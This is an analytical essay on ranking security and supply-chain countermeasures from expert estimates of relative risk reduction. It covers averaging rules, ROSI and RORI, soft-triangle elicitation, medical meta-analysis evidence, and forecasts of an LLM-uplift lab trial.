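If scores are only ordinal, the ranking by score per unit of cost can depend on which numbers the analyst assigns to the ratings. Suppose an expert rates the effect of countermeasure A as low, B as medium and C as high, and the analyst codes these ratings as 1, 2 and 3. If A costs $10,000, B $40,000 and C $50,000, their scores per $10,000 are 1, 0.5 and 0.6, so A ranks first. Coding the same ratings as 1, 5 and 10 changes the scores per $10,000 to 1, 1.25 and 2, so A ranks last.

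Averages have the same defect. In an example from Roberts, experts rate the loudness of two groups of machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group scores 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3, and the other scores 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33. Recoding the five levels as 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100 keeps their order but changes the averages to 65 and 63.33, so the first group now ranks as louder. The second group has the higher median under any coding that keeps the order.

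Stevens did not want to outlaw averages of ordinal scores, because they often lead to useful results. But he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. One remedy is to assign an amount to each label. *Combining Technical and Financial Impacts for Countermeasure Selection* counts a "minor" loss of assets as $1,000 and a "serious" one as $1,000,000. The scores are then on a ratio scale, but the quality of the ranking depends on how accurate those amounts are.

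### Averaging the estimates of several experts

If experts inflate their estimates by different factors, each expert's own ranking stays the same, but the ranking of their averages may change. Suppose two experts estimate how many dollars of loss countermeasures A and B each prevent per dollar spent, and the second expert then inflates both estimates tenfold, perhaps by assuming a baseline ten times as high.

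| | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Expert 2 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.5 | 1.25 | A |
| Geometric mean | 1.41 | 1.22 | A |
| Expert 2, inflated tenfold | 10 | 15 | B |
| Arithmetic mean after inflation | 6 | 8 | B |
| Geometric mean after inflation | 4.47 | 3.87 | A |

The arithmetic mean gives the most influence to whoever uses the biggest numbers. Here it puts B ahead of A once expert 2 inflates their estimates by more than a factor of two. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so a tenfold inflation by expert 2 multiplies both A's and B's mean by √10 and leaves A ahead by the same proportion. With n experts, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product, and each expert's inflation still scales every countermeasure's mean equally.

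Roberts reports a 1989 theorem, which he proved with the mathematician János Aczél, that the geometric mean is the only averaging rule that meets four conditions. The rule must be continuous, treat all the experts alike, and return x when every expert says x. If each expert's answers are rescaled by a different factor, the result must also change only by a rescaling. A study of air pollution and energy use in San Diego used the geometric mean for a panel whose members gave 100 to the factor they thought most important for energy demand, 50 to one half as important, and so on.

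Even when everyone's answers are expressed relative to the same reference, the ranking by arithmetic mean can depend on which reference is chosen. Roberts gives an example with scores for three computer systems, R, M and Z, on five benchmarks. Dividing every score by R's score on the same benchmark gives Z the highest arithmetic mean, 1.07 against 1.00 for R. Dividing by M's scores instead gives R the highest, 1.32 against 1.08 for Z. The geometric mean ranks R first both times.

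The geometric mean has weaknesses of its own. If expert 1 had added 10 to both original answers, A would still have had the higher arithmetic mean (6.5 to 6.25), but B would have had the higher geometric mean (4.06 to 3.46). A single answer of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, however effective the other experts think the countermeasure is. Nor does the geometric mean solve the problem with ordinal scores, since recoding them may stretch some steps more than others.

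The case for the geometric mean is strongest when the experts' units or baselines differ. If they all estimate what percentage of the same risk a measure removes, they have no unit to choose, and comparisons of either arithmetic or geometric means are meaningful. A high answer may then reflect something the expert knows, which the analyst would not want to cancel out.

### Whether to buy at all

A countermeasure pays for itself if R0 × E is greater than C, so the baseline R0 must be above C/E. This break-even baseline is $50,000 for A, about $76,900 for C and $80,000 for B.

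To use these figures, the firm only needs to know whether its baseline is above or below each one, not its exact value. The two analysts agreed on a vulnerability of 40% and a loss of $1 million, so the baseline is $400,000 times the yearly chance of a bad batch. A breaks even at a chance of 12.5%, C at about 19% and B at 20%. The analysts put the chance at 15% and 50%, both above A's break-even point, so they can agree to buy A without settling their dispute. For B or C, they need to settle whether the chance is above or below roughly 20%.

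Shared inflation now matters. If the true baseline is $40,000 and the analyst inflates it fivefold to $200,000, the order is still right, but all three measures appear to pay for themselves when none does. Measure A, for example, would cost $10,000 and prevent only $8,000 of loss. Kantor's condition therefore protects a defender dividing up a fixed budget, but not whoever sets the size of that budget.

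A common rule for setting cybersecurity budgets also depends on the absolute baseline. It comes from a 2002 model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026) summarises the model's best-known result as a limit on spending of about 37% of the expected loss. For the laptop maker, the limit is $22,200 at a baseline of $60,000, which allows A alone, and $74,000 at a baseline of $200,000.

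The model assumes that risk falls smoothly as spending rises. Stogner and Voicu note that real purchases come in discrete amounts, so they treat the limit as a guide. At a baseline of $90,000, the limit would be $33,300 and would rule out C, although C's net benefit of $8,500 is the highest of the three.

### Return on security investment

Firms often combine the ranking and the decision to buy in a single figure, the return on security investment (ROSI):

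ROSI = (R0 × E − C) / C = R0 × E/C − 1

ROSI is the reduction-to-cost ratio minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every ratio does not change their order, so ROSI ranks countermeasures for a single threat the same way at any baseline. Its sign does depend on the baseline, because ROSI is positive only when the measure prevents more loss than it costs. Stogner and Voicu recommend ROSI mainly for small, short-term decisions, since it leaves out uncertainty and the lower value of money received later.

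*Combining Technical and Financial Impacts* uses a different index, the return on response investment (RORI), which adds the yearly value of the existing infrastructure, V, to the denominator:

RORI = (R0 × E − C) / (C + V)

An earlier version of the index had no defined value for doing nothing and took no account of the size of the system. Adding V solves both problems, but it makes the order depend on the baseline. Rearranging the formula shows why:

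RORI = (R0 × E + V) / (C + V) − 1

V is a constant added to both the risk reduction and the cost, so R0 is no longer a factor common to every ratio. The table compares the two indices for A, B and C, with V set at $75,000.

| Countermeasure | ROSI, baseline $60,000 | ROSI, baseline $200,000 | RORI, baseline $60,000 | RORI, baseline $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 300% | 2.4% | 35.3% |
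| B | −25% | 150% | −8.7% | 52.2% |
| C | −22% | 160% | −8.8% | 64.0% |

ROSI gives the order A, C, B at both baselines. RORI gives A, B, C at the lower baseline and C, B, A at the higher one. RORI is the same as ROSI when V is zero. When V is very large, the denominators are almost equal, so RORI ranks measures by net benefit. Between these extremes, it is a mixture of the two rules.

In the index's own case study, a slightly higher estimate of the expected loss would change the recommendation. A company has anti-malware software on 900 of its 2,700 user computers and expects to lose €100,000 a year to malware. It can protect one more computer for €17, which removes 1% of the risk, 1,100 more for €18,700, which removes 39%, or all 1,800 for €40,600, which removes 65%. With an infrastructure value of €75,000, RORI is 1.31% for one computer, 21.66% for 1,100 and 21.11% for all 1,800, so the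 study recommends protecting 1,100. If the expected loss were above about €103,800, an increase of less than 4%, RORI would favour protecting all 1,800.

ROSI would rank the single computer first at any expected loss, but that ranking is little use here because the company has to choose one of the three options. The incremental comparison is more informative. Protecting all 1,800 computers instead of 1,100 prevents another €26,000 of loss for another €21,900, so the company gains €4,100 a year if it can spare the money. RORI would also have ranked that option first if the infrastructure had been worth more than about €89,700, even though the value of the firewalls a company already owns doesn't affect what the software costs or how much loss it prevents.

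## Asking experts how much each countermeasure reduces the risk

Kantor's proposal to ask experts directly for E, the relative risk reduction, combines the result that the baseline cancels out with a claim about what experts know:

1. With one threat and a fixed budget, the ranking depends only on E and cost.
2. Experts know more about what their countermeasures do than about how often attacks happen.
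3. A defender should therefore ask them for E, and not for the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence.

The algebra proves the first premise. The second is a claim about people, and it is more plausible for some threats than for others.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, argue that experts often cannot give a useful probability for a deliberate attack, because attackers know things that analysts do not. An estimate can also become less accurate than a random guess if attackers find out which sites the defender considers unlikely targets and strike those. Brown and Cox also quote an evaluation of a crisis-warning system from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Simple models that relied on past events came close to the accuracy target of 80%, but a model that only predicts more of the same misses the start of every new conflict.

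Experts have a better basis for estimating the effects of countermeasures. Egan and colleagues found that some had figures from their employers' engineering studies, while others had a broader view of the industry, often because they worked with a particular plan or tool. Experts who work with a tool know it well but may have reasons to overrate it.

The second premise is weaker for measures that work by deterrence. An engineer can test how many counterfeit chips a scanner detects, but how many counterfeiters it deters depends on the same hidden intentions that make the threat hard to estimate. Asking experts for E therefore moves that uncertainty into their answers instead of removing it.

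The premise may be false for some natural hazards. Analysts who estimate flood frequencies can extend the river records with geological traces of older floods, as the National Research Council describes. Mature risk assessments can still be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more, but a supply-chain manager is unlikely to improve on them. The conclusion still holds for these hazards, but for a different reason. The records supply the baseline, so experts only need to be asked about the countermeasure's effect.

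### One question instead of three

An analyst who asks for threat, vulnerability and consequence separately has to multiply the answers, and multiplying averages can give the wrong result if the factors rise and fall together. Suppose parts are scarce every other year. In those years the laptop maker faces a 25% chance of a counterfeit batch and a 60% chance that it gets past rushed inspectors. In other years the figures are 5% and 20%. Multiplying the averages, 15% and 40%, by a $1 million loss gives the familiar $60,000 a year. But the risk is $150,000 in a year of shortage and $10,000 in a normal one, so the true average is $80,000. Multiplying the averages would therefore wrongly rank a $70,000 risk above counterfeits.

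*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) lists ignoring dependence between the factors as one of the formula's defects. The National Research Council judged the formula inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, partly because threat, vulnerability and consequence are usually not independent in terrorism. An expert who estimates the overall risk reduction can account for this dependence without describing it, but the question doesn't prompt them to.

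Asking a single question also avoids disputes about how a countermeasure works, as with the watchdog in Egan and colleagues. An expert should answer 50% whether they think the dog deters half of all thieves and catches none, or deters none and catches half. An expert who expects it to deter 30% and catch 30% of the rest should answer 51%, because 0.7 × 0.7 leaves 49% of the risk. These similar answers don't show whether the dog deters thieves or catches them, which could matter later because a deterred thief may rob the neighbours.

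Percentages also make answers from large and small firms comparable without requiring any firm to disclose its losses. Guo, Kantor and colleagues note in *Supply Chain Threats and Countermeasures* that firms learn what works from painful setbacks and are unwilling to share that information.

### The five-point tool

Egan and colleagues interviewed 34 supply-chain experts individually for at least half an hour each. According to Guo and colleagues, recruitment began with the project's advisory board and spread from there, and 18 of the 34 also joined focus groups. The groups had four to six members and met over Zoom.

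Each group first discussed the threats and agreed on what each countermeasure meant. A training video of three or four minutes introduced the tool. Each expert then saw a threat and a countermeasure on the screen, such as counterfeit parts and the analysis of their physical appearance, with this instruction: "Please estimate the amount by which this Countermeasure reduces the risk of this threat." The word "amount" might suggest dollars, but the scale runs from 0 to 100%, so the answer is a relative reduction. The expert gives it by moving five coloured points:

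- The blue point marks the 50-50 value, or median. The expert thinks the true reduction is as likely to be above it as below it.
- Two green points mark the low and high ends of the range.
- Two yellow points, which the expert may leave alone, make the extremes on either side more probable.

The experts judged 7 to 12 threat-countermeasure pairs in 15 to 20 minutes, or roughly one to three minutes per pair. Nuclear safety studies may take days of an expert's time. This method's speed makes it affordable for an ordinary firm, but leaves the experts little time to think through complications such as the link between shortages and rushed inspections.

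Egan and colleagues did not formally test the tool's usability, relying instead on anecdotal reports that it is usable enough. They also did not check in their study whether the estimates were accurate. Kantor had earlier warned that when any tool shows experts a curve and asks them to approve it, they may accept it just to get to the next question, not because they believe it.

### What the groups found

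One group consisted of four industry experts with about 60 years' experience between them. Egan and colleagues report that this group judged cryptographic authentication of firmware much more effective against counterfeit parts than examining each part or checking serial numbers against a database. The experts' combined curve for authentication peaked at a larger risk reduction and was narrower, which indicates less uncertainty.

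For extreme weather, the group rated two measures clearly above monitoring forecasts: diversifying suppliers and transport, and regularly practising emergency plans. One expert firmly believed that monitoring achieves little, but the curve for monitoring would have been broad even without that opinion. A likely reason, according to one participant, is that a forecast is only as useful as the plan the firm carries out when bad weather is coming.

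Guo and colleagues report results for a different set of countermeasures. Experts rated vetting suppliers as much more effective than examining parts, and diversifying suppliers as modestly more effective than monitoring forecasts, but they disagreed considerably about most of the measures. Egan and colleagues advise against merging the results of separate groups, because two groups can use the same phrase for different measures.

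Neither set of results includes the cost of the measures, so both rank them by effect alone. Firmware authentication could lose its lead once a firm divides risk reduction by cost, as A lost its lead to C.

### The soft triangle

Analysts often turn an expert's answers into a probability distribution by asking for the lowest, most likely and highest values and drawing a triangle that peaks at the most likely one. Kantor shows the problem with an expert who answers 20, 40 and 80. The triangle has twice as much area above 40 as below it, so a value above 40 becomes twice as likely as one below it. (Kantor writes that it is three times as likely.) The expert may not have meant to imply this.

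The soft triangle instead treats the middle answer as the median and bends the longer side until half of the probability lies on each side. Let L, M and H be the low, median and high values, with the longer side on the right. In the version that Egan and colleagues use, the density, which is the height of the curve at x, is

f(x) = (x − L) / (M − L)² for x between L and M

f(x) = [1 / (M − L)] × [(H − x) / (H − M)]ᵏ for x between M and H

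k = 2 × (H − M) / (M − L) − 1

The shorter side is a straight line. The longer side starts at the same height and falls to zero at H, and the exponent k sets how steeply it falls. If the longer side is on the left, the same formulas apply, mirrored.

For 20, 40 and 80, k is 2 × 40/20 − 1, or 3, and the peak height is 1/20. The area on the left is ½ × 20 × 1/20, and the area on the right is 40 × 1/20 ÷ (3 + 1), so both are one half, as they should be. The average on the left is two-thirds of the way from 20 to 40, or 33.3. On the right, most of the probability lies close to 40, and the average is 48. Since each side has half the probability, the overall average is (33.3 + 48)/2, or about 40.7.

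The mean stays close to the median however far the expert drags the high point. Moving that point from 80 to 100 raises the mean by only 0.3 percentage points, because the curve bends more sharply to keep half of the probability on each side of the median. In this version of the curve, the mean differs from the median by at most a twelfth of the length of the shorter side, or 1.7 percentage points here.

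Kantor noticed that the curve was "fairly tight" and proposed a wider one for experts who really consider the extreme value plausible. The yellow points also let experts widen the curve. If the expert lifts the right-hand point until that side of the curve is flat, the chance that the measure removes more than 60% of the risk rises from 3% to 25%, and the mean rises from 40.7 to 46.7. In the worked example, an increase half that size would put B ahead of C. Moving the yellow points is optional, but it can therefore affect the ranking more than the high value, which every expert has to give.

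### Combining several experts' curves

The tool can combine the experts' curves by a mean or a median. The mean takes a weighted average of their heights:

Combined f(x) = Σ wⱼfⱼ(x) / Σ wⱼ

Here fⱼ is expert j's curve and wⱼ is that expert's weight. The printed formula leaves the weights out of the numerator, evidently by mistake. For the median, the tool takes the middle of the experts' probabilities that the reduction is below x, and repeats this for every x. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70% that a measure removes less than 40% of the risk. The median is then 20% and the mean is 33%.

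The analyst can weight experts equally, by their stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, or by the narrowness of their ranges. Weights based on narrowness can differ much more than weights based on stated confidence. In an example from Egan and colleagues, one expert expects a reduction of 21–22% and another expects anything from 0 to 50%. The first range is one-fiftieth as wide, so it gets 50 times the weight, while the confidence scale could give it at most seven times the weight. A narrow range may reflect knowledge or overconfidence, but it gets the same weight either way.

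Averaging the curves keeps disagreement visible. If two experts are sure of very different values, the combined curve has two peaks. Some conventional methods would instead produce one peak between them, at a value both experts reject. The tool also marks each expert's median with a red dot, whose height shows the expert's confidence. A moderator can show the group the chart and invite everyone to revise their estimates, as in the Delphi method of repeated anonymous rounds. Egan and colleagues are wary of pushing for consensus this way, because it could conceal real uncertainty.

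They prefer the median for simulations because a single extreme opinion affects it less. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* also supports the median because, when experts are independent and well calibrated, the median curve is better calibrated than the mean curve. An expert is well calibrated if things they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Neither condition is safe to assume here, because recruitment spread outwards from one advisory board, the groups talked before they judged, and nobody had measured the members' calibration. Adding experts also doesn't make up for knowledge that they all lack. Kantor illustrates this with the old joke about asking 1,000 people to guess the size of the emperor's nose, which gives a very precise average even if none of them knows anything about him.

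### Why expected risk reduction needs the mean

Whichever combined curve the analyst chooses, the expected risk reduction is the curve's mean, not its median (the 50-50 value). Suppose there is a 60% chance that a new authentication scheme removes 10% of the risk and a 40% chance that it removes 90%. The median reduction is 10%, but the mean is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90%, or 42%. At a baseline of $60,000, the scheme prevents an average of $25,200 of loss a year. It is therefore worth buying if it costs $20,000, although an analyst who used the median would estimate a saving of only $6,000.

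If a firm had 100 similar plants, about 60 would save $6,000 each and about 40 would save $54,000 each, for a total of roughly $2.52 million, which is 100 times the mean saving. The median describes a typical plant and leaves out the large savings that make the scheme worthwhile. With a sharp soft triangle, the mean and median are nearly equal, so using the wrong one does little harm, but the error grows when the tails are lopsided or the experts are divided.

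Multiplying the mean of E by the mean of R0 is only safe if the two are uncorrelated. In general,

Mean(E × R0) = Mean(E) × Mean(R0) + Cov(E, R0)

The last term, the covariance, is negative if the countermeasure tends to work less well when the risk is greater. Suppose an inspection scheme removes 40% of the counterfeit risk in normal years but only 10% in years of shortage, when inspectors are overwhelmed. Multiplying its mean E of 25% by the mean baseline of $80,000 gives a saving of $20,000 a year. The actual savings are $4,000 in a normal year and $15,000 in a year of shortage, an average of $9,500. A rival measure that removes 20% of the risk every year saves more, an average of $16,000, despite its lower mean E.

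If both cost the same, ranking them by mean E would put the worse one first, even though there is only one threat. Kantor's first premise therefore needs a more exact definition of E, as the share of total expected loss that a measure removes. For the inspection scheme, that share is $9,500 out of $80,000, or about 12%. An interviewer could ask what fraction of all losses over many years the measure would prevent. Egan and colleagues do not specify this definition, and they list the specifics of a threat such as a hurricane among the sources of uncertainty in E. A stronger hurricane causes more damage and may also defeat more of the measures against it.

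### Existing defences, different harms and negative effects

Two experts can correctly give different answers if their firms already have different defences. Suppose authentication stops 65 of every 100 equally harmful counterfeit batches, and serial-number checks would stop 50, including 40 that authentication also stops. Adding serial-number checks removes 50% of the risk in a firm without authentication, but 29% of the remaining risk in a firm that has it, because the checks stop 10 of the 35 batches that authentication misses. Averaging the two answers gives about 40%, which is wrong for both firms.

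This weakens the claim that answers from large and small firms are comparable, since a large firm probably has more defences in place. Kantor's formula for risk includes a variable for existing defences, but the on-screen instruction does not mention them. A group may agree in discussion on which defences to assume, but stating them in the question would be safer.

Experts may also be thinking of different harms, since each may choose how to measure the loss. Egan and colleagues found that some judged a hurricane by its damage to a factory and others by whether it stopped trucks. The choice of measure can change the answer. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, a disaster closes one of a laptop firm's two factories, and an outside factory helps to meet demand ten days later. At one distribution centre, the results imply that the outside factory removes 83% of the increase in average delivery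 time, 69% of the fall in the share of orders delivered on time, and 55% of the quantity of late products. If three experts each used a different one of these measures, their answers would differ by up to 28 percentage points even if they agreed on the facts.

Road engineers avoid this confusion by keeping a separate figure for each kind of harm. The CMF Clearinghouse, an American database of road safety studies, records the proportion of crashes that remains after a countermeasure. One study estimates that 56% of all crashes and 23% of angle crashes remain after a traffic signal is installed, so E is 44% for all crashes and 77% for angle crashes. The guide to the database warns users not to apply the figure for angle crashes to all crashes.

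A signal also tends to cause more rear-end crashes, for which the guide gives an illustrative value of 1.58. E is then −58%, which a scale from 0 to 100% can't record. The CMF Clearinghouse cautions that if a treatment's margin of error includes 1.0, the treatment may reduce crashes, make no difference or increase them. If an expert thinks a countermeasure is equally likely to cut a risk by 20% or raise it by 20%, the mean effect is zero. But if the expert has to enter the increase as zero, the mean becomes a 10% reduction, and a countermeasure with no expected benefit appears to have some.

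This problem arose in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Countermeasures in ICT Supply Chains Through Elicitation-Informed Simulation* (Lei, Saleh and colleagues, 2023), which matched the experts' curves to a simulated inspection of motherboards. When every board was inspected with only 10% accuracy, the simulated effectiveness was about −210%, so the risk more than tripled. The researchers gave such results a probability of zero and dropped them. This mattered little here, because substantial harm appeared only at accuracies of 40% or less, which are worse than chance.

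For measures that are more likely to have harmful side effects, an interviewer could ask what percentage of the risk would remain, as road engineers do. An answer above 100% would mean that the measure increases the risk. But if every expert underestimated the remaining risk by the same proportion, the ranking could change, as it did when B overtook C. Extending the scale for E below zero would also let experts report an increase in risk, and would avoid this problem.

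## Evidence on relative and absolute judgements

The laptop maker's countermeasures A, B and C each removed the same percentage of the risk at a baseline of $60,000 as at $200,000. Real countermeasures may not. Suppose the company could instead spend $10,000, the cost of A, on inspectors who have time to prevent only $12,000 of loss a year, however many bad batches arrive. At the lower baseline, the inspectors would remove 20% of the risk, the same as A. At the higher baseline, they would still prevent $12,000, or 6% of the risk, while A would prevent $40,000. An expert who had seen the inspectors remove 20% of the risk at a small firm and expected the same at a large one would overestimate their effect more than threefold.

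Asking experts for E therefore works best if the percentage stays steady as the baseline changes. Experts must also be able to judge the percentage, which needs different evidence. Medical trials can help show whether it stays steady, because doctors often test the same treatment on groups of patients at very different risk.

### How an effect can vary with the baseline

Suppose that 20% of the untreated patients in a trial have a heart attack, against 15% of those who take a drug. The untreated group supplies the baseline. A statistician can describe the drug's effect in at least four ways:

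- The risk difference is 20% − 15%, or 5 percentage points. This is the absolute risk reduction.
- The risk ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. It equals 1 − E, so E is 25%.
- The odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here it is (15/85) ÷ (20/80), or about 0.71.
- The risk ratio for the good outcome compares the patients who escape a heart attack. It is 85/80, or about 1.06.

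All four measures fit this trial equally well, but they give different predictions for patients with a different baseline risk. The table shows, for each measure, how many percentage points of risk the drug would remove if that measure stayed constant.

| Measure that stays constant | Baseline 10% | Baseline 20% | Baseline 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Risk ratio (constant E) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
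| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Risk ratio for the good outcome | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, compared these four measures and found that the two risk ratios differ most in their predictions. The people at greatest risk gain most if E is constant, but least if the ratio of good outcomes is constant.

Two of the four rows give impossible answers when the baseline risk is low. If only 4% of untreated patients had heart attacks, a constant risk difference would imply a risk of minus 1% for treated patients, and a constant ratio of good outcomes would imply that 102% of them stay healthy. A constant E between 0 and 100% never gives an impossible answer, but a constant risk ratio can when a measure increases risk. For example, doubling a risk of 60% would give 120%.

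The odds ratio avoids that problem but is harder to interpret. *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis* notes that the two ratios are nearly equal when both risks are below about 10%, so the choice between them matters little for rare events. The laptop maker's yearly chance of building counterfeit parts into its machines is 15% × 40%, or 6%, so evidence about odds ratios also applies to E in that case.

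### What medical trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials of the same treatment. These results always differ somewhat by chance. Statisticians call variation beyond chance "heterogeneity", and a measure of the treatment's effect that stays steady across baseline risks should show less of it.

Engels, Schmid and colleagues (2000), in *Heterogeneity and statistical significance in meta-analysis*, examined 125 meta-analyses. Risk differences usually varied more between studies than odds ratios did, although heterogeneity was common with both. The choice of measure rarely changed the conclusion about a treatment, and no meta-analysis showed a significant benefit on one measure and significant harm on the other.

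In a larger sample of 551 systematic reviews, Deeks found that risk ratios and odds ratios were more consistent on average than risk differences, and that neither ratio was more consistent than the other. In a second sample, of 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent an unwanted event had the greatest absolute benefit in the trials with the highest baseline risk. The constant-E row of the table shows the same pattern.

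Later researchers measured the size of the gap with a statistic called I². It is the share of the variation between trial results that comes from real differences rather than chance:

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects and σ² is the typical variance due to chance within a trial. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Turner and Higgins, 2015) fitted a model to 3,873 meta-analyses from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. For a new meta-analysis, the model predicts a median I² of 21% with risk ratios, 22% with odds ratios and 41% with risk differences. The predictions overlap a good deal, with the middle half of the predicted values running from 9% to 39% for risk ratios and from 24% to 61% for risk differences.

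Rhodes and colleagues also grouped the meta-analyses by how far apart the trials' baselines were, which comes closest to a security analyst's question. The medians below exclude meta-analyses with an estimated I² of zero, and the last two columns show what share of meta-analyses these were.

| Gap between highest and lowest baseline | Meta-analyses | Median I², risk ratio | Median I², risk difference | I² of zero, risk ratio | I² of zero, risk difference |
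|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | 1,952 | 48% | 54% | 68% | 60% |
| 20 to 40 points | 1,003 | 51% | 56% | 48% | 38% |
| 40 to 60 points | 545 | 49% | 62% | 35% | 23% |
| 60 to 80 points | 281 | 55% | 66% | 27% | 17% |
| Over 80 points | 92 | 57% | 71% | 18% | 7% |

The advantage of the risk ratio grows from 6 points in the first row to 14 in the last. But risk ratios also become less consistent as the baselines spread out, so E is more stable than the absolute reduction but not constant. Some of the decline down each column may occur because meta-analyses with many trials are likely to include a wider range of baselines and also have a better chance of detecting heterogeneity. Half of these meta-analyses had three trials or fewer.

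Rhodes and colleagues compared the risk ratio of dying with the risk ratio of surviving in meta-analyses of deaths. Heterogeneity appeared only with the survival ratio in 12% of the meta-analyses, and only with the death ratio in 3%. An interviewer should therefore ask by what percentage a countermeasure reduces losses, not by what percentage it increases the chance of a year without losses.

The largest comparison, *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022), covers 64,929 Cochrane meta-analyses. I² was more than one percentage point higher for the risk difference than for the ratio measures in about 40% of them, and more than one point lower in only 10–15%. Many of these meta-analyses came from the same reviews and were not independent, but the pattern was similar when the researchers kept only the largest one from each review. Rhodes and colleagues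 used an earlier edition of the same database, so the two studies confirm each other less strongly than their sizes suggest.

Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2015 critique by Poole, Shrier and VanderWeele, and explain that tests for heterogeneity can be expected to be positive more often with risk differences than with odds ratios. A higher count of positive results might therefore reflect the test instead of how the treatments' effects vary. I² has a related weakness, because it depends on how precise the trials are as well as on how much the effects vary. If τ² and σ² are both 1, I² is 50%. Trials four times as large would cut σ² to 0.25 and raise I² to 80%, although the true effects vary as much as before.

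Zhao and colleagues therefore also divided the spread of the true effects by the size of the average effect. Risk differences again varied more, but this ratio is also flawed because it becomes very large when the average effect is close to zero. Zhao and colleagues present their findings as support for the claim, not proof of it.

Trial length gives one reason, unrelated to how treatments work, to expect steadier ratios. *Estimation of Effect Heterogeneity in Rare Events Meta-Analysis* points out that a longer trial increases the risk difference but doesn't change the risk ratio, as long as both groups take part for the same time. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 2% to 1.6%, a relative reduction of 20% and an absolute reduction of 0.4 percentage points. Over five years, the chance of at least one incident falls from 9.6% to 7.7%. The relative reduction is almost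 the same, at 19%, but the absolute reduction has grown to 1.9 points. An expert who estimates the relative reduction therefore doesn't need to know whether the analyst is thinking of one year or five.

Given these results, a constant E is a more sensible starting assumption than a constant number of dollars for a security analyst with no better information. It should fit a filter that catches a fixed share of bad batches well, but not inspectors with a fixed capacity. The trials provide no evidence about opponents who change their plans in response to a countermeasure, because diseases don't do that.

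### Judging a risk as a whole or in parts

To test Kantor's proposal directly, researchers would ask experts to estimate both the relative and the absolute risk reduction from countermeasures whose effects had already been measured, then compare the errors. The studies below provide less direct evidence, and their results are mixed.

A relative risk reduction is a single overall judgement, and some evidence suggests that people are bad at those. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments* (2018), Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg cite studies by Weinstein and by Sommestad and colleagues for the finding that people struggle to rate the overall risk of a threat. By their account, raters agree more when they judge the threat's probability and severity separately.

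An experiment by Karlzén and colleagues suggests that probability is harder to judge than severity. They asked 14 researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency to rate 23 threats to a fictional financial company's payment software. The raters scored each threat from 1 to 5 for severity and for its probability over the next year. On the probability scale, 1 meant less than 1% and 5 meant more than 50%. Karlzén and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and close to 0 if their disagreement is much larger than the differences between threats. For a single rater using ordinary written descriptions, the 95% confidence interval was 0.34 to 0.66 for severity but only 0.06 to 0.28 for probability.

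Part of that gap may come from the scale. The raters put 79% of their probability ratings in the bottom two categories, so there was little difference between threats for them to agree on. Their agreement also doesn't show that the ratings were accurate, since 14 colleagues can all make the same mistake. Still, the result supports Kantor's view that an interviewer should avoid asking how likely an attack is.

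It is less clear that the interviewer should then ask for one overall percentage. An expert could instead say by what percentage a countermeasure reduces each factor. If eT, eV and eC are the relative reductions in threat, vulnerability and consequence, then

E = 1 − (1 − eT) × (1 − eV) × (1 − eC)

Suppose an expert thinks that authentication will deter 10% of counterfeiters, catch 25% of the batches that still arrive, and reduce the damage from the rest by 20%. The remaining risk is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 54% of the original, so E is 46%. This version needs no baseline either, but it brings back the error of multiplying averages when the factors rise and fall together, and the expert has to answer three questions instead of one.

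Splitting a problem into parts doesn't always help. The Swedish experiment mainly tested a table that broke each threat into the attacker, the weakness, the action and the asset affected. Overall, the table did not improve the raters' agreement or confidence, or make the task easier. When rating severity from the table, the three raters who claimed the most expertise agreed with one another more than the other raters did. They may also have done better with the table than with ordinary text, while the others seemed to do worse with it. Three people are too few to be sure, but an interviewer might reasonably let each expert choose between the table and text.

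### Forecasts compared with a trial

Kantor's proposal assumes that experts know more about the size of an effect than about the baseline. A trial of AI assistance in biology gives a rare chance to compare their errors about the two, although it tested something that might raise a risk, not a countermeasure. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots.

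Before they knew the results, 77 forecasters predicted how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the first two.

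| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | +15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | +10 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 |

The forecasters as a whole overestimated the baseline by a factor of 1.8 and the ratio by a factor of 2.9, so they did worse on the relative effect. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, overestimated the baseline by a factor of 4.5 but the ratio by a factor of only 1.7. The superforecasters came close on the baseline and were less accurate on the ratio. Only the virologists' estimates fit Kantor's assumption that specialists judge effects better than levels.

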